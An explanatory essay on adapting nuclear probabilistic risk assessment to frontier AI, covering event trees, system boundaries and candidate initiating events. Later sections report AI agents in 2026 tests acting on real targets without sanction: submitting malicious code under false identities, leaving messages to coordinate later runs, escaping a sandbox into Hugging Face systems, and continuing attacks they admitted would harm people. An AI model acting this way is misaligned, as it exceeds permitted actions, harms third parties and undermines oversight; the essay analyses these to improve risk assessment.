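# Initiating events, system boundaries and end states in risk models for frontier AI

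## How a nuclear risk model is built

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex installation will have a serious accident, how it could happen, and what the consequences would be. Engineers developed it largely for nuclear power plants, where severe accidents are too rare for counting them to give a good estimate of any one plant's risk. Analysts instead list the ways a serious accident could start, work out which safeguards would have to fail in each case, and combine the failure rates of the parts.

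The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the safety commitments that developers signed at the AI summit in Seoul all call for assessments of large-scale risk from the most capable AI, but they leave the method largely open, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is an obvious candidate. But anyone who uses it for AI has to choose which events can begin an accident, where the system's boundary lies and which end states count as failure. For a nuclear plant, these are more or less settled before the analysis starts.

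A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. It can write software, explain a chemical reaction or plan a trip, though nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks. People seldom use the model on its own. A company that deploys one adds tools such as a web browser, software that carries the model through long tasks, filters that block some requests and answers, and monitoring for abuse. Jackson and colleagues take the whole system as the thing to assess. They also prefer the full term "risk model" for the analyst's account of how harm could occur, to avoid confusion with the AI model.

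### The three questions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) breaks risk into three questions: which accidents are possible, how probable each one is, and what harm would follow from it. Kaplan and Garrick introduced this "triplet" in 1981, and the NRC has used it ever since, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC guide to the method.

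An older, still common definition of risk is probability multiplied by consequence. The product is convenient for comparing with a numerical goal, but it loses information. Suppose one kind of accident injures one person every year and another injures a thousand people once in a thousand years. Both average one injury a year, but a sensible manager would treat them differently. The triplet keeps them distinct and also describes how each accident unfolds, which an engineer needs to know to fix anything.

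The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, was the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear power plants. It was also the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees, the method's two main branching diagrams. The study showed, contrary to the prevailing view, that a break in a small pipe could contribute more to risk than the large break that plants had to be designed to withstand.

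### From initiating event to end state

Here, a hazard is a source of possible harm that exists before anything has gone wrong. In a reactor it is chiefly the radioactive core, though nuclear documents also apply the word to fires, floods and earthquakes. RA-S-1.4, a 2021 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society, defines an initiating event as "a perturbation to the plant during a plant operating state" that challenges the control and safety systems, where failure of those systems could lead to an undesirable end state or a release of radioactive material. The standard's practical test is whether the plant's status has changed in a way that requires a response. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.254, reproduces the definition and sets out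 a procedure for finding such events.

An initiating event is distinct from its cause. A storm, a fault in a substation and an operator's mistake can each cut a plant off from the grid, but the initiating event in all three cases is loss of offsite power, because the plant has to respond to the same condition. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* illustrates the distinction with earthquakes. After a mild earthquake, the initiating event is typically a manual shutdown of the reactor; for stronger ones, analysts typically assume a loss of offsite power. Analysts then group initiating events by the response each one requires, which keeps the list manageable.

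An initiating event is the start of an event sequence, not an accident in itself. The same standard describes an event sequence as an initiating event under specified starting conditions, followed by the successes or failures of systems, safety functions and operators, and ending in a specified end state. Many event sequences end safely, and nuclear analysts generally keep the term "accident sequence" for those that lead to core damage.

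The plant boundary separates what the analyst models in detail from what acts on the plant from outside. Equipment failures, human errors, and fires or floods that start within the plant are internal; earthquakes, high winds and floods from elsewhere are external. The boundary is partly a matter of convention. Although the grid is outside the plant, loss of offsite power counts as an internal event unless something like an earthquake caused it. Fires inside the plant once counted as external because analysts drew the boundary around each piece of equipment rather than around the site. Some analysts included fires and floods in "internal events" and others did not, which is one reason the NRC thought a glossary necessary. Two published risk figures for the same plant may therefore cover different sets of events.

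Nuclear risk models mostly leave out deliberate attacks. The NRC excludes malevolent behaviour from its definition of human error, and Siu and colleagues give security-related scenarios as an example of what past plant studies omitted.

A plant operating state describes what the plant is doing when the initiating event occurs, such as running at full power, sitting in cold shutdown, or moving between the two. Analysts characterise each state by conditions such as the water level, the temperature, the status of the containment building, and how much heat the fuel is still giving off. The state matters because the same disturbance can require different responses in different states. Analysts concentrated on full power until a 1990 French study showed that core damage during low-power and shutdown operation could, under some conditions, be about as frequent as at full power. The NRC then sponsored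 shutdown studies of two American plants.

An end state is a set of conditions that the analyst selects to describe the plant at the end of a chain of events. The most common kind of nuclear study has two main end states, success and core damage. Core damage means damage to the fuel severe enough that the radioactive material it gives off could harm the public if it escaped. Analysts define it in terms of something they can calculate. The NRC's 1990 study of five plants treated core damage in a pressurised-water reactor as beginning when the water fell to the top of the active fuel. Other analyses use the temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel, often with a limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius).

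These definitions depend on one another. Analysts can recognise a perturbation only if they know the system's normal state, and it counts as an initiating event only if it could lead to an end state that someone has already decided matters.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree works forward from one initiating event. At each safeguard the path splits into a branch for success and a branch for failure, and every complete path through the tree is one event sequence.

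Take a plant that loses its outside power supply 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average. It has a backup supply that fails 1 time in 100 and a second backup that fails 1 time in 1,000. If both fail, the cooling pumps stop and the core overheats. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.) The tree has three paths:

| First backup | Second backup | Calculation | Frequency per year | End state |
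|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 | Safe shutdown |
| Fails | Works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.999 | 0.000999 | Safe shutdown |
| Fails | Fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 | 0.000001 | Core damage |

The last path gives one core damage event per million years. The three frequencies add up to 0.1 because every loss of power follows exactly one path.

If the plant has years of test records for the backup, the analyst can estimate a figure like 1 in 100 directly from them. Otherwise the analyst uses a fault tree, which starts from a single failure, here "first backup fails", and works backward to its possible causes. Logic gates join the causes. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and small probabilities roughly add. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. The NRC lists some ways a diesel generator can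 fail: a plugged radiator, a faulty load sequencer (the device that connects equipment to the generator in the right order), bad fuel oil and worn bearings. If these had probabilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in 1,000, their combined probability under an OR gate would be about 1 in 100. The analyst keeps splitting causes into smaller ones until there are data for each.

Fault trees attach to the event tree at its branch points. In the NRC glossary's example, the initiating event is a jump from an aeroplane and the safeguards are a main and a reserve parachute. The fault tree for "reserve chute fails" includes a tangled chute, a broken rip cord and a dead battery. The analyst solves both diagrams together to get a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that suffice for the bad outcome. For a reactor, one such set is loss of offsite power together with failure of every emergency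 generator. Broken electric cooling pumps are not part of the set, because the pumps would have no power anyway.

A real study has many initiating events, each with its own tree. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum over all the sequences that end in core damage:

CDF = Σ ( f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ )

Here f is the frequency of the initiating event, and each p is the probability that the next safeguard fails, given what has already happened in that sequence. (Safeguards that work contribute factors close to 1.) Suppose the same plant also has a small pipe break once in a thousand years, and emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 500. That adds two core damage events per million years to the one from loss of power, for a total of three, so the pipe break contributes twice as much as loss of power even though it is rarer.

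Much of the difficulty lies in estimating how likely one system is to fail given that another has already failed. The first calculation treated the two backups as independent. Suppose instead that both are diesel generators fed from one tank, and that bad fuel can stop them together, so that the second fails 1 time in 10 when the first has failed. Loss of power would then lead to core damage at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 per year, or once in 10,000 years. That is a hundred times as often as in the first calculation, even though each generator's own failure rate could be unchanged. Engineers call a shared failure like this a common-cause failure, and the Reactor Safety Study also found that such failures were important.

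Fault trees have limits that more data cannot remove. They allow only success or failure, and they do not represent timing. NRC guidance also warns that their focus on failures can hide harmful interactions between parts that have not failed.

### Three levels of analysis

Nuclear analysts divide the sequence from disturbance to public harm into three levels, and the end state of one level is the starting point of the next. Level 1 runs from the initiating event to core damage. Level 2 runs from core damage to a release of radioactive material, with branches for whether the containment (the steel or concrete structure around the reactor) stays intact. Level 3 covers the resulting deaths, illness and economic loss, which depend on weather, population and evacuation.

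Accidents that damage a reactor's core can differ greatly in how much they harm the public. Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 were both core damage accidents, but Chernobyl released about two million times as much radioactive iodine-131, according to figures collected by Siu and colleagues.

Because of that gap, analysts also use a second measure alongside CDF. Large early release frequency (LERF) is the frequency of rapid, unmitigated releases of airborne radioactive material from the containment that occur before emergency measures outside the plant have taken effect, and so might cause acute harm to people nearby. "Early" depends on evacuation rather than a fixed number of hours, so LERF depends partly on conditions outside the plant's boundary. Both frequencies are expressed per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

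The NRC's safety goals limit the risk to people. For an average individual near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the total risk of prompt death from other causes, and there is a matching limit for cancer deaths. Checking these limits directly would require a full Level 3 study, so the agency uses surrogate metrics, which measure an intermediate state that tracks the final harm and are easier to calculate. LERF is the surrogate for prompt deaths, and CDF is the surrogate for cancer deaths. CDF suits reactors whose solid fuel can overheat to the point of core damage, but it does not suit some other designs.

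The reference values in common use in the United States are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage frequency (CDF) and 1 in 100,000 for large early release frequency (LERF). Siu and colleagues compiled plant operators' estimates, most of them from 2008 or later. For 61 reactors, CDF ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median near 5 in 100,000. For 55 reactors, LERF ranged from about 8 in 100 million to 3 in 100,000, with a median near 3 in a million. The CDF estimates imply roughly a 1 in 20 chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the American fleet over ten years, if the plants didn't change.

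Such numbers are more uncertain than they look. In most of the older studies that reported a range, the upper end was nearly ten times the lower end or more. Those ranges typically cover only uncertainty about the inputs, and leave out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure or is missing something. A PRA describes what could happen and how likely each outcome is on present knowledge, like the odds for a pair of dice. Siu and colleagues are firm that it does not predict what will happen.

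### Why the method suits a reactor

Counting past accidents is simpler than building a risk model, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often core damage occurs. American light-water reactors had one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years, or about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year. With so little data, the plausible range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. The estimate also assumes that all plants are identical and unchanging, which Siu and colleagues reject because plants differ in design and have improved over time.

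Probabilistic risk assessment in effect replaces one question that nobody can answer from experience, how often a particular plant will suffer core damage, with many smaller ones that analysts can answer from operating data. Pumps, valves and generators are numerous, fail often enough to count, and are similar enough that failure counts from some can be applied to others. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared failure rates from operating records with those in earlier risk studies, the two generally agreed. Early estimates of how often initiating events occur were based on expert judgment, and they turned out to be too high once the records were long enough to check them.

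A nuclear risk model only works if the analyst knows how the system's parts fit together, which is unusually feasible for a reactor. A reactor has one main hazard, radioactive material, most of it in the core. Its layout is fixed and documented, so an engineer can trace which pumps depend on which power supply. It has only a few operating states. Commercial plants have also run for decades under a regulator that collects records of their failures.

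Even so, analysts have missed things. The Reactor Safety Study, finished in 1975, included only a cursory analysis of what that year's fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama implied for risk. Detailed fire models were developed later. Analysts can repair such an omission by adding a branch to the model, provided the plant itself does not change. Jackson and colleagues argue that frontier AI differs because nuclear engineers can specify and bound the ways a plant fails, but nobody can yet do the same for a general-purpose AI system, which operates in open-ended settings.

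## Where to draw the boundary of the system

Nuclear analysts agree on where the plant is, though they may disagree about whether a fire inside it counts as internal. A frontier AI model has no comparable site, because the same trained network can run in a public chat service, in another company's software, inside the laboratory that built it and on a stranger's computer, with different safeguards in each place. The analyst has to decide early how much of this to include in the risk model, because identifying the safeguards between a disturbance and a harm requires first deciding whose safeguards count.

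### Five candidate boundaries

Whatever lies inside the boundary becomes a component, and the analyst has to model how it fails. Whatever lies outside enters as a given condition, such as the number of people who try to misuse the model in a year. A safeguard gets credit when the analyst counts it as lowering the risk. At least five boundaries are plausible for AI:

| Boundary | Components | Outside conditions | Who holds the data | Safeguards that get credit |
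|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The trained network | Prompts, filters, tools, users | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Refusals learned in training, filtering of training data |
| Model with filters and monitoring | The network, the filters, the monitoring and the staff who act on alerts | Tools, users, customers' software | Mostly the developer | Also blocked requests and account bans |
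| Deployed product | All of the above, plus tools, agent software and users | Possible targets, other companies' systems | Developer, product company and customers, each in part | Also limits on permissions, isolated test areas, human approval |
| Developer's organisation | Models used internally, staff, code review, security, management | Customers, competitors, the wider public | The developer, much of it confidential | Access controls, code review, incident response |
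| Society | AI systems, attackers, targets, outside defences | Little except broad political and economic trends | Many parties, none with the whole picture | Any of the above, plus targets' own security and emergency services |

The boundaries get wider down the table, except that the one around the developer's organisation excludes customers and their products, though it includes models that the company uses only internally.

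The weights are the numbers that training produces. They are the easiest of the five to define, and assessing them means estimating what the model could do for anyone who had it. The main evidence is capability testing, which gives only a lower bound because testers can fail to draw out a capability that the model has. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which proposes applying the nuclear method to AI, makes this point. Capability tests also don't give a probability of harm, because harm usually requires a target and, in cases of misuse, a person with a motive, and both are outside this boundary.

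Adding the filters and monitoring brings the assessment closer to what the public uses, but the analyst then has to know which filters each release has. Anthropic offers its Mythos 5 model by invitation only, for defensive security work, and ships it without the safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests or answers) built into its generally available sibling, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An analyst who assumed that all Anthropic models have these classifiers would be wrong about Mythos 5.

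The developer holds most of the evidence at this boundary. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists usage patterns and the monitoring of training among its evidence. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An outside analyst could not run that search without the company's cooperation.

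Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole deployed system. One reason to do so is that what a frontier system can do depends on the prompts, the connected tools and the other software it interacts with, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Users are difficult to treat as components, though. A customer who approves a harmful action by mistake resembles a plant operator who turns the wrong valve, an error that nuclear risk models cover. But those models mostly leave out saboteurs, and a customer who wants to do harm resembles one. A risk model for AI misuse has to include malicious users, either as components or as an outside condition with an estimated frequency.

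*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws the system boundary around the developer's organisation. It analyses a coding agent working inside a generic AI company, where the agent can change the company's code and perhaps the processes that train and test its models. The system also includes the staff who direct and oversee the agent, the checks its code must pass, the monitoring, and the policies that govern these. The paper assumes safeguards drawn from public documents, such as human review of code and restricted execution. It treats any reliance on a control that outsiders cannot verify as something the developer should disclose.

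Carlucci and colleagues keep harm to society outside the system boundary. They regard society as a higher-level stakeholder with losses of its own, and argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to yield usable requirements. If someone steals the weights, for example, the developer loses intellectual property, but the theft may also let a dangerous technology spread without control, which is a loss to society.

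Only the widest boundary lets the analyst include the defences that determine whether an attempt does any damage, including the target's own security, but it makes the risk model much larger and harder to test. Wisakanto and colleagues sort AI hazards into domains that run from the system's internal workings, through its interactions with other systems and its surroundings, to its spread through society. They think both ends of this range are especially difficult to assess, because the internal workings are hard to interpret and social effects combine in complicated ways. The interactions in between are easier to trace.

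An analyst can use more than one boundary and link the resulting studies. Nuclear studies link their levels of analysis at points such as core damage, and theft of the weights could similarly link a study of the developer to a study of society. That link would be less informative than the nuclear one. A nuclear analyst can pass on physical quantities, such as how much radioactive material escaped and when, but an analyst who knows only that a set of weights was stolen would still not know who has them, what those people want or how well they can run the model.

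### Model, system or developer in law

The EU rules cover a company because of the model it provides, whereas California's SB 53 applies to the developer directly. The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act addresses the modelling of systemic risk in Measure 3.3. According to Jackson and colleagues, this measure applies to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as general-purpose models with systemic risk. SB 53, according to Carlucci and colleagues, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risk, including loss of control.

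In both cases the duty falls on the company that provides or develops the model, rather than on each company that builds a product with it. But who has the duty doesn't determine the boundary of the risk model. A provider can include the filters, the likely tools and the likely users in its assessment, and it has good reason to, since model weights cause no harm until someone runs them. Carlucci and colleagues note that neither the European nor the Californian rules define loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

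Legal categories can also influence where a company draws the system boundary. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may exploit thresholds or definitions to reduce their regulatory burden, and that general-purpose systems do not fit easily into one category. Under international standards, an organisation should establish its role relative to the AI system, for example as producer, provider or customer. A company such as Google or Microsoft is both producer and provider.

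### The operating-domain argument

Some safety engineers doubt that any of these boundaries makes a general-purpose model assessable. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, builds the case on an idea from automated driving. An operational design domain is a description of the conditions in which an automated system is supposed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, so a claim that the car is safe means little until someone states the conditions. Laid out in steps, her argument is:

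1. Risk combines the probability of a hazard with the severity of the harm, and both depend on where and how people use the system.
2. Assessors therefore need a defined operating domain before they can identify hazards systematically.
3. General-purpose models have no defined operating domain, and the number of possible applications is enormous.
4. Assessing the risk of such a model as a whole is therefore intractable.

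Khlaaf supports the argument by comparing AI to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements and no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle across all domains. She considers it unproductive to insist on solving the general problem first. She proposes bounding the assessment by deployment, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. In each one, the assessor works through a list that covers the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise, the characteristics of vulnerable groups and the assets at stake.

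Drawing the boundary around one intended use works well for a hospital that wants to know whether a model is safe for summarising patient records, because the users, tools and likely errors are known. It works less well for misuse, because an attacker need not keep to the intended use. Ziosi and colleagues argue that assessors must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, but find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Assessors who examine each use separately could judge every risk acceptable and still overlook the person who asks a general chat assistant for help with an attack.

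Analysts can also bound the assessment by scenario. They pick one path to harm, such as a certain kind of criminal group using a model in a certain kind of cyberattack, split it into steps and estimate a probability for each. Carlucci and colleagues think this is feasible for cyber misuse, where MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, provides a standard set of steps and decades of threat intelligence provide some numbers. They think it does not work for loss of control, which has no agreed steps, no catastrophic precedent and no mature way to measure a model's propensity to cause it. Even a good estimate covers only its own scenario, and adding several together gives the total risk only if the scenarios cover every path to harm and do not overlap.

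The third option is to bound the assessment by the harm. The analyst first chooses the outcomes to assess, for example from legal thresholds for catastrophe, and then looks for routes to them. Jackson and colleagues limit their scope in this way to catastrophic misuse involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to parts of loss of control. They leave out job losses and algorithmic bias. Wisakanto and colleagues search both forward from the system's capabilities and backward from the areas where harm could occur.

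For catastrophic risk, bounding the system by harm is the most convincing reply to Khlaaf. Her second premise is too strong if it requires a list of every application. Nuclear analysts don't list every possible cause of a power loss, because many causes call for the same response and can share one entry. Similarly, thousands of everyday uses of an AI model may have no plausible route to mass casualties, while a few dangerous ones share steps. Her argument still matters, though, because nobody can be sure of having found all the routes in an open-ended system. The result is therefore only the risk from the listed routes, not the model's total risk.

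Analysts can draw any kind of boundary too narrowly because it makes the analysis easier. Wisakanto and colleagues warn of this in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given context. To keep the argument manageable, an assessor may choose a context narrower than the one in which the system operates, or could operate, and so exclude some risks. For example, an argument might assume that every filter is running and every user is a paying customer with a verified account. It could be sound under those assumptions and still not apply to a copy of the model running elsewhere without filters.

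The framework requires assessors to record their assumptions, which lets a reader see that a boundary is narrow but does not widen it. The reader would also need to know who, if anyone, is assessing what the boundary leaves out.

### Weights that leave the developer

Once strangers have the weights, whether through theft or open release, the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans no longer protect anyone from that copy. In a study bounded by the developer's organisation, theft counts as a loss and a planned release does not, although both can start the same event sequences in society. For an openly released model, the analyst should therefore use the society boundary and give credit only to safeguards that travel with the weights or exist independently of them.

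Some safeguards stay with a model's weights when they are copied. For example, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, assessed this method in October 2026 for protein models with openly available weights. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning (further training on new data).

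Fine-tuning by a third party is a problem even with the narrowest boundary, because it changes the weights that the developer assessed. A nuclear analyst would know about a major change to the plant and would reopen the study. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service on its own computers can watch for harmful changes and test the result. If it releases the weights openly, however, it may never learn that a modified version exists, so the original assessment should include fine-tuning as one of the things that outsiders can be expected to do.

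Responsibility also becomes harder to assign when companies fine-tune a model and reuse it across sectors, because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the distinction between users and producers starts to break down. The company that modifies a model knows the new training data and the new purpose, but it may know little about how the original developer trained the model or what safety tests the model passed.

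### Products and agents from several companies

Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on another company's model. The bank assumes that the model will refuse dangerous requests, and the developer assumes that the bank checks who its users are. Each company relies on the other's safeguard in its risk assessment, but neither confirms that it works in the combined product. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no standard way to list dependencies and responsibilities when setting the scope of an assessment, which leaves blind spots where the parts of a system join. Proposals for an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into a system, address part of this problem.

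When many products share one model, a single flaw in the model could defeat a safeguard in all of them at once, just as bad fuel in a shared tank can stop two diesel generators. Assessments that draw the boundary around each product also miss this risk, because they treat the products as separate systems. Someone has to look across products to capture it, and the developer is usually better placed to do that than any of its customers.

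Agents from different developers may also interact, such as when one company's purchasing agent negotiates with another company's sales agent. Wisakanto and colleagues list harmful coordination and unforeseen competition among the failures that can arise between AI systems but not from one system alone. No single developer's organisation contains both agents or has full logs of both sides. An analyst can treat the other agent as an outside condition if its behaviour is reasonably stable. If the two agents adapt to each other, the analyst has to include both as components, which extends the boundary towards society or whoever runs the marketplace where they interact.

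### A model that acts during a test

In July 2026 AISI gave seven AI models a security challenge on a simulated network, in a total of 122 runs. In 10 runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

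AISI had switched on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. Both were common practice in such tests. The route to the internet was already open, so the models did not break out of the isolated environment.

Most of the candidate boundaries fit this event poorly. A study of the weights could include the model's behaviour but none of the defences that stopped it. A study of the model with its filters might count classifiers that were not running as defences. The deployed product does not fit because the tested configurations were not on sale, and the developer's organisation does not fit because the test took place outside it. Only the society boundary includes the maintainer who rejected the code. The activity started on July 25, but AISI's own security team did not notice unusual traffic until July 28. The team contained the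 incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Risk models can include such events and keep the narrower boundaries by borrowing the idea of an operating state from nuclear risk analysis, which studies a reactor separately at full power and during shutdown. Analysts can likewise treat a capability test as a distinct state of an AI system, with some safeguards deliberately out of service and others, such as the tester's monitoring and network controls, in their place. A risk model that covers only normal commercial use omits that state. AISI concludes that harm may come from capable agents in internal research or privileged-access settings, as well as from deliberate misuse of public models.

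Other incidents in 2026 reached the outside world by different routes. In the four that Anthropic assessed in September, an outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake connected the models to the internet even though their instructions described a simulation without access. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasted these accidental connections with an OpenAI case in which agents escaped containment, and with AISI's deliberate choice to allow access. He said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. The differences also matter for a risk model, because escape is the failure of a barrier, an accidental connection is an error in test setup, and deliberate access is a starting condition that the analyst should have on record before the run begins.

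It is doubtful whether a model's own training should be credited as a safeguard in such a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation and gave models increasing evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Six of the seven models compared frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Even so, an analyst who relied on question-and-answer tests could give too much credit to restraint that does not carry over to long tasks. AISI (2026) now takes the cautious position that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

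The July test also shows how hard it is to estimate a rate for such events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent. But AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had created, and that later agents found and used them. The test design treated the runs as separate, but they were connected through the internet, so what happened in one run could change the odds of unsanctioned actions in later ones.

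## What can count as an initiating event

The AISI test produced 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. To calculate a frequency from these results, an analyst first has to decide what counts as the initiating event. It could be each unsanctioned action, each run with at least one, or an earlier step such as connecting the agents to the internet. The nuclear definition of an initiating event rules out some of these choices.

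### Four tests from the nuclear definition

By that definition, an initiating event must be a perturbation that requires a response and could lead to harm if the response fails. It must also have a frequency, because the formula for core damage frequency starts with how often each event occurs.

1. It is an event, which happens at a particular time, and not a standing condition.
2. It departs from normal operation.
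3. It calls for a response, and harm could follow if the response failed.
4. It has a frequency that someone could count, at least in principle.

A radioactive core is not an initiating event because it is always present. Planned refuelling happens at a particular time, but it is not an initiating event either because it is part of normal operation. A broken lamp in the car park is a departure from normal operation, but it does not count because no safety system has to respond to it.

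To identify the events that call for a response, an analyst must know what the safeguards are meant to preserve. The NRC bases the selection of initiating events on a plant's safety functions, such as removing heat from the fuel. An AI system needs a similar list of safety functions, which might include keeping an agent within its permissions and withholding help with weapons.

### Candidates for AI

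The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) hosts the website of the project that adapts the nuclear method to AI. In *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, published on that site, CARMA suggests four possible initiating events: jailbreaking followed by hostile use, fine-tuning that changes the model's behaviour, a mistake about something important, and a sudden jump in capabilities. The table adds four more.

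| Candidate | An event? | Outside normal operation? | Calls for a response? | Countable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | Yes | Not for a public service | Yes, a refusal or a block | Only if someone recognises it |
| Successful jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes, detection and repair | Partly, since some go unnoticed |
| Fine-tuning that changes behaviour | The training is, the new behaviour is not | Only if the change is unwanted | Yes, if someone can still intervene | On a hosted service, but not for open weights |
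| Serious error | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, with a definition of "serious" |
| Sudden capability gain | The gain is, the capability is not | Usually | Yes, new tests and safeguards | Barely, since each case differs |
| Release of a model | Yes | No | Not in itself | Yes, but the developer decides it |
| Theft of weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | In principle, with little public data |
| First unauthorised action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the word "first" |

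A public chatbot constantly receives malicious requests, and refusing them is part of its normal operation. These requests resemble the small fluctuations that a reactor's control system corrects without shutting the plant down. They are also hard to count, because careful attackers make their requests look innocent.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A successful jailbreak changes the system's condition and calls for a response, so it is a much better candidate for an initiating event than the request alone. CARMA combines the jailbreak with the hostile use that follows, but an event tree should separate them because the developer may be able to close the account in between. Discovering a technique also differs from using it. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone, the weakness remains until the developer fixes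 it, and that one discovery may lead to thousands of separate uses.

Fine-tuning passes the last two tests only where the developer can still monitor it, such as on the developer's own hosted service. When the weights are open, the developer can't monitor fine-tuning, so only outside defences can respond to it.

Models make mistakes routinely, so a wrong answer is usually closer to a component failure than to an initiating event. An agent deleting a company's live database is closer to an initiating event, because the company has to respond at once. "An agent deletes data outside its task" is a better definition of this event than "an error that causes serious harm", because analysts use the event tree to work out whether harm follows. The first definition also covers cases in which a backup prevents serious harm.

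A sudden capability gain is harder to classify. It could come from training, a new tool or a better way of prompting an old model, and the developer may find out months later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of danger from the company's own models, lists the possibility of sudden change with scale among its limitations. In most cases, analysts should treat the gain like a modification to a plant and reopen the study, because the hazard has changed. The gain starts an event sequence only if the system is already running somewhere that the new capability defeats a safeguard.

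Releasing a model is a planned change of operating state, much like starting up a reactor, but an accidental release, or one with a filter switched off by mistake, would be an initiating event. Theft of a model's weights passes the tests more easily than anything else in the table, except that data on such thefts are scarce.

An unauthorised action by a model can also count as an initiating event, provided that someone has written down what the model may do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in July 2026 several OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breakout was a clear departure from normal operation. In the AISI test the internet connection was open on purpose, so the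 departure came later, when the agents acted against real people. The definition must leave out the word "first" because a model can have only one first unauthorised action, so the event would have no frequency.

### An attempt is not yet a failure

In its *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022), the American Nuclear Society (ANS) calls an outside event, such as an earthquake of a given strength, a hazard event. The disturbance it causes inside the nuclear plant is the initiating event. The same hazard can lead to different initiating events, depending on its severity. In the standard's example, an earthquake with a ground acceleration above 0.75g (three quarters of the acceleration due to gravity) may break a coolant pipe as well as cutting offsite power. Some hazard events cause no initiating event, as when a plant keeps running through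 a hurricane.

To get the frequency of an initiating event, the analyst multiplies the frequency of each hazard event by the probability that it causes the disturbance, and adds up the results:

f(initiating event) = Σ f(hazard event) × P(initiating event | hazard event)

Suppose moderate earthquakes occur once in 100 years and cut the power 1 time in 5, while severe ones occur once in 10,000 years and always cut it. Earthquakes then cause 0.002 + 0.0001 = 0.0021 power losses a year. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the examples below unless a source is named.)

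In a risk model for AI misuse, an attacker's attempt can be treated like an earthquake in a seismic analysis. The initiating event is the attempt's effect on the system, for example when the model gives dangerous help that its filters should have blocked. If there are 2,000 attempts a year and 1 in 100 gets through, the initiating event occurs 20 times a year. Attempts also vary in strength, from those of a casual amateur to those of a well-funded team, and an analyst can sort them into bands as seismic analysts do with earthquakes.

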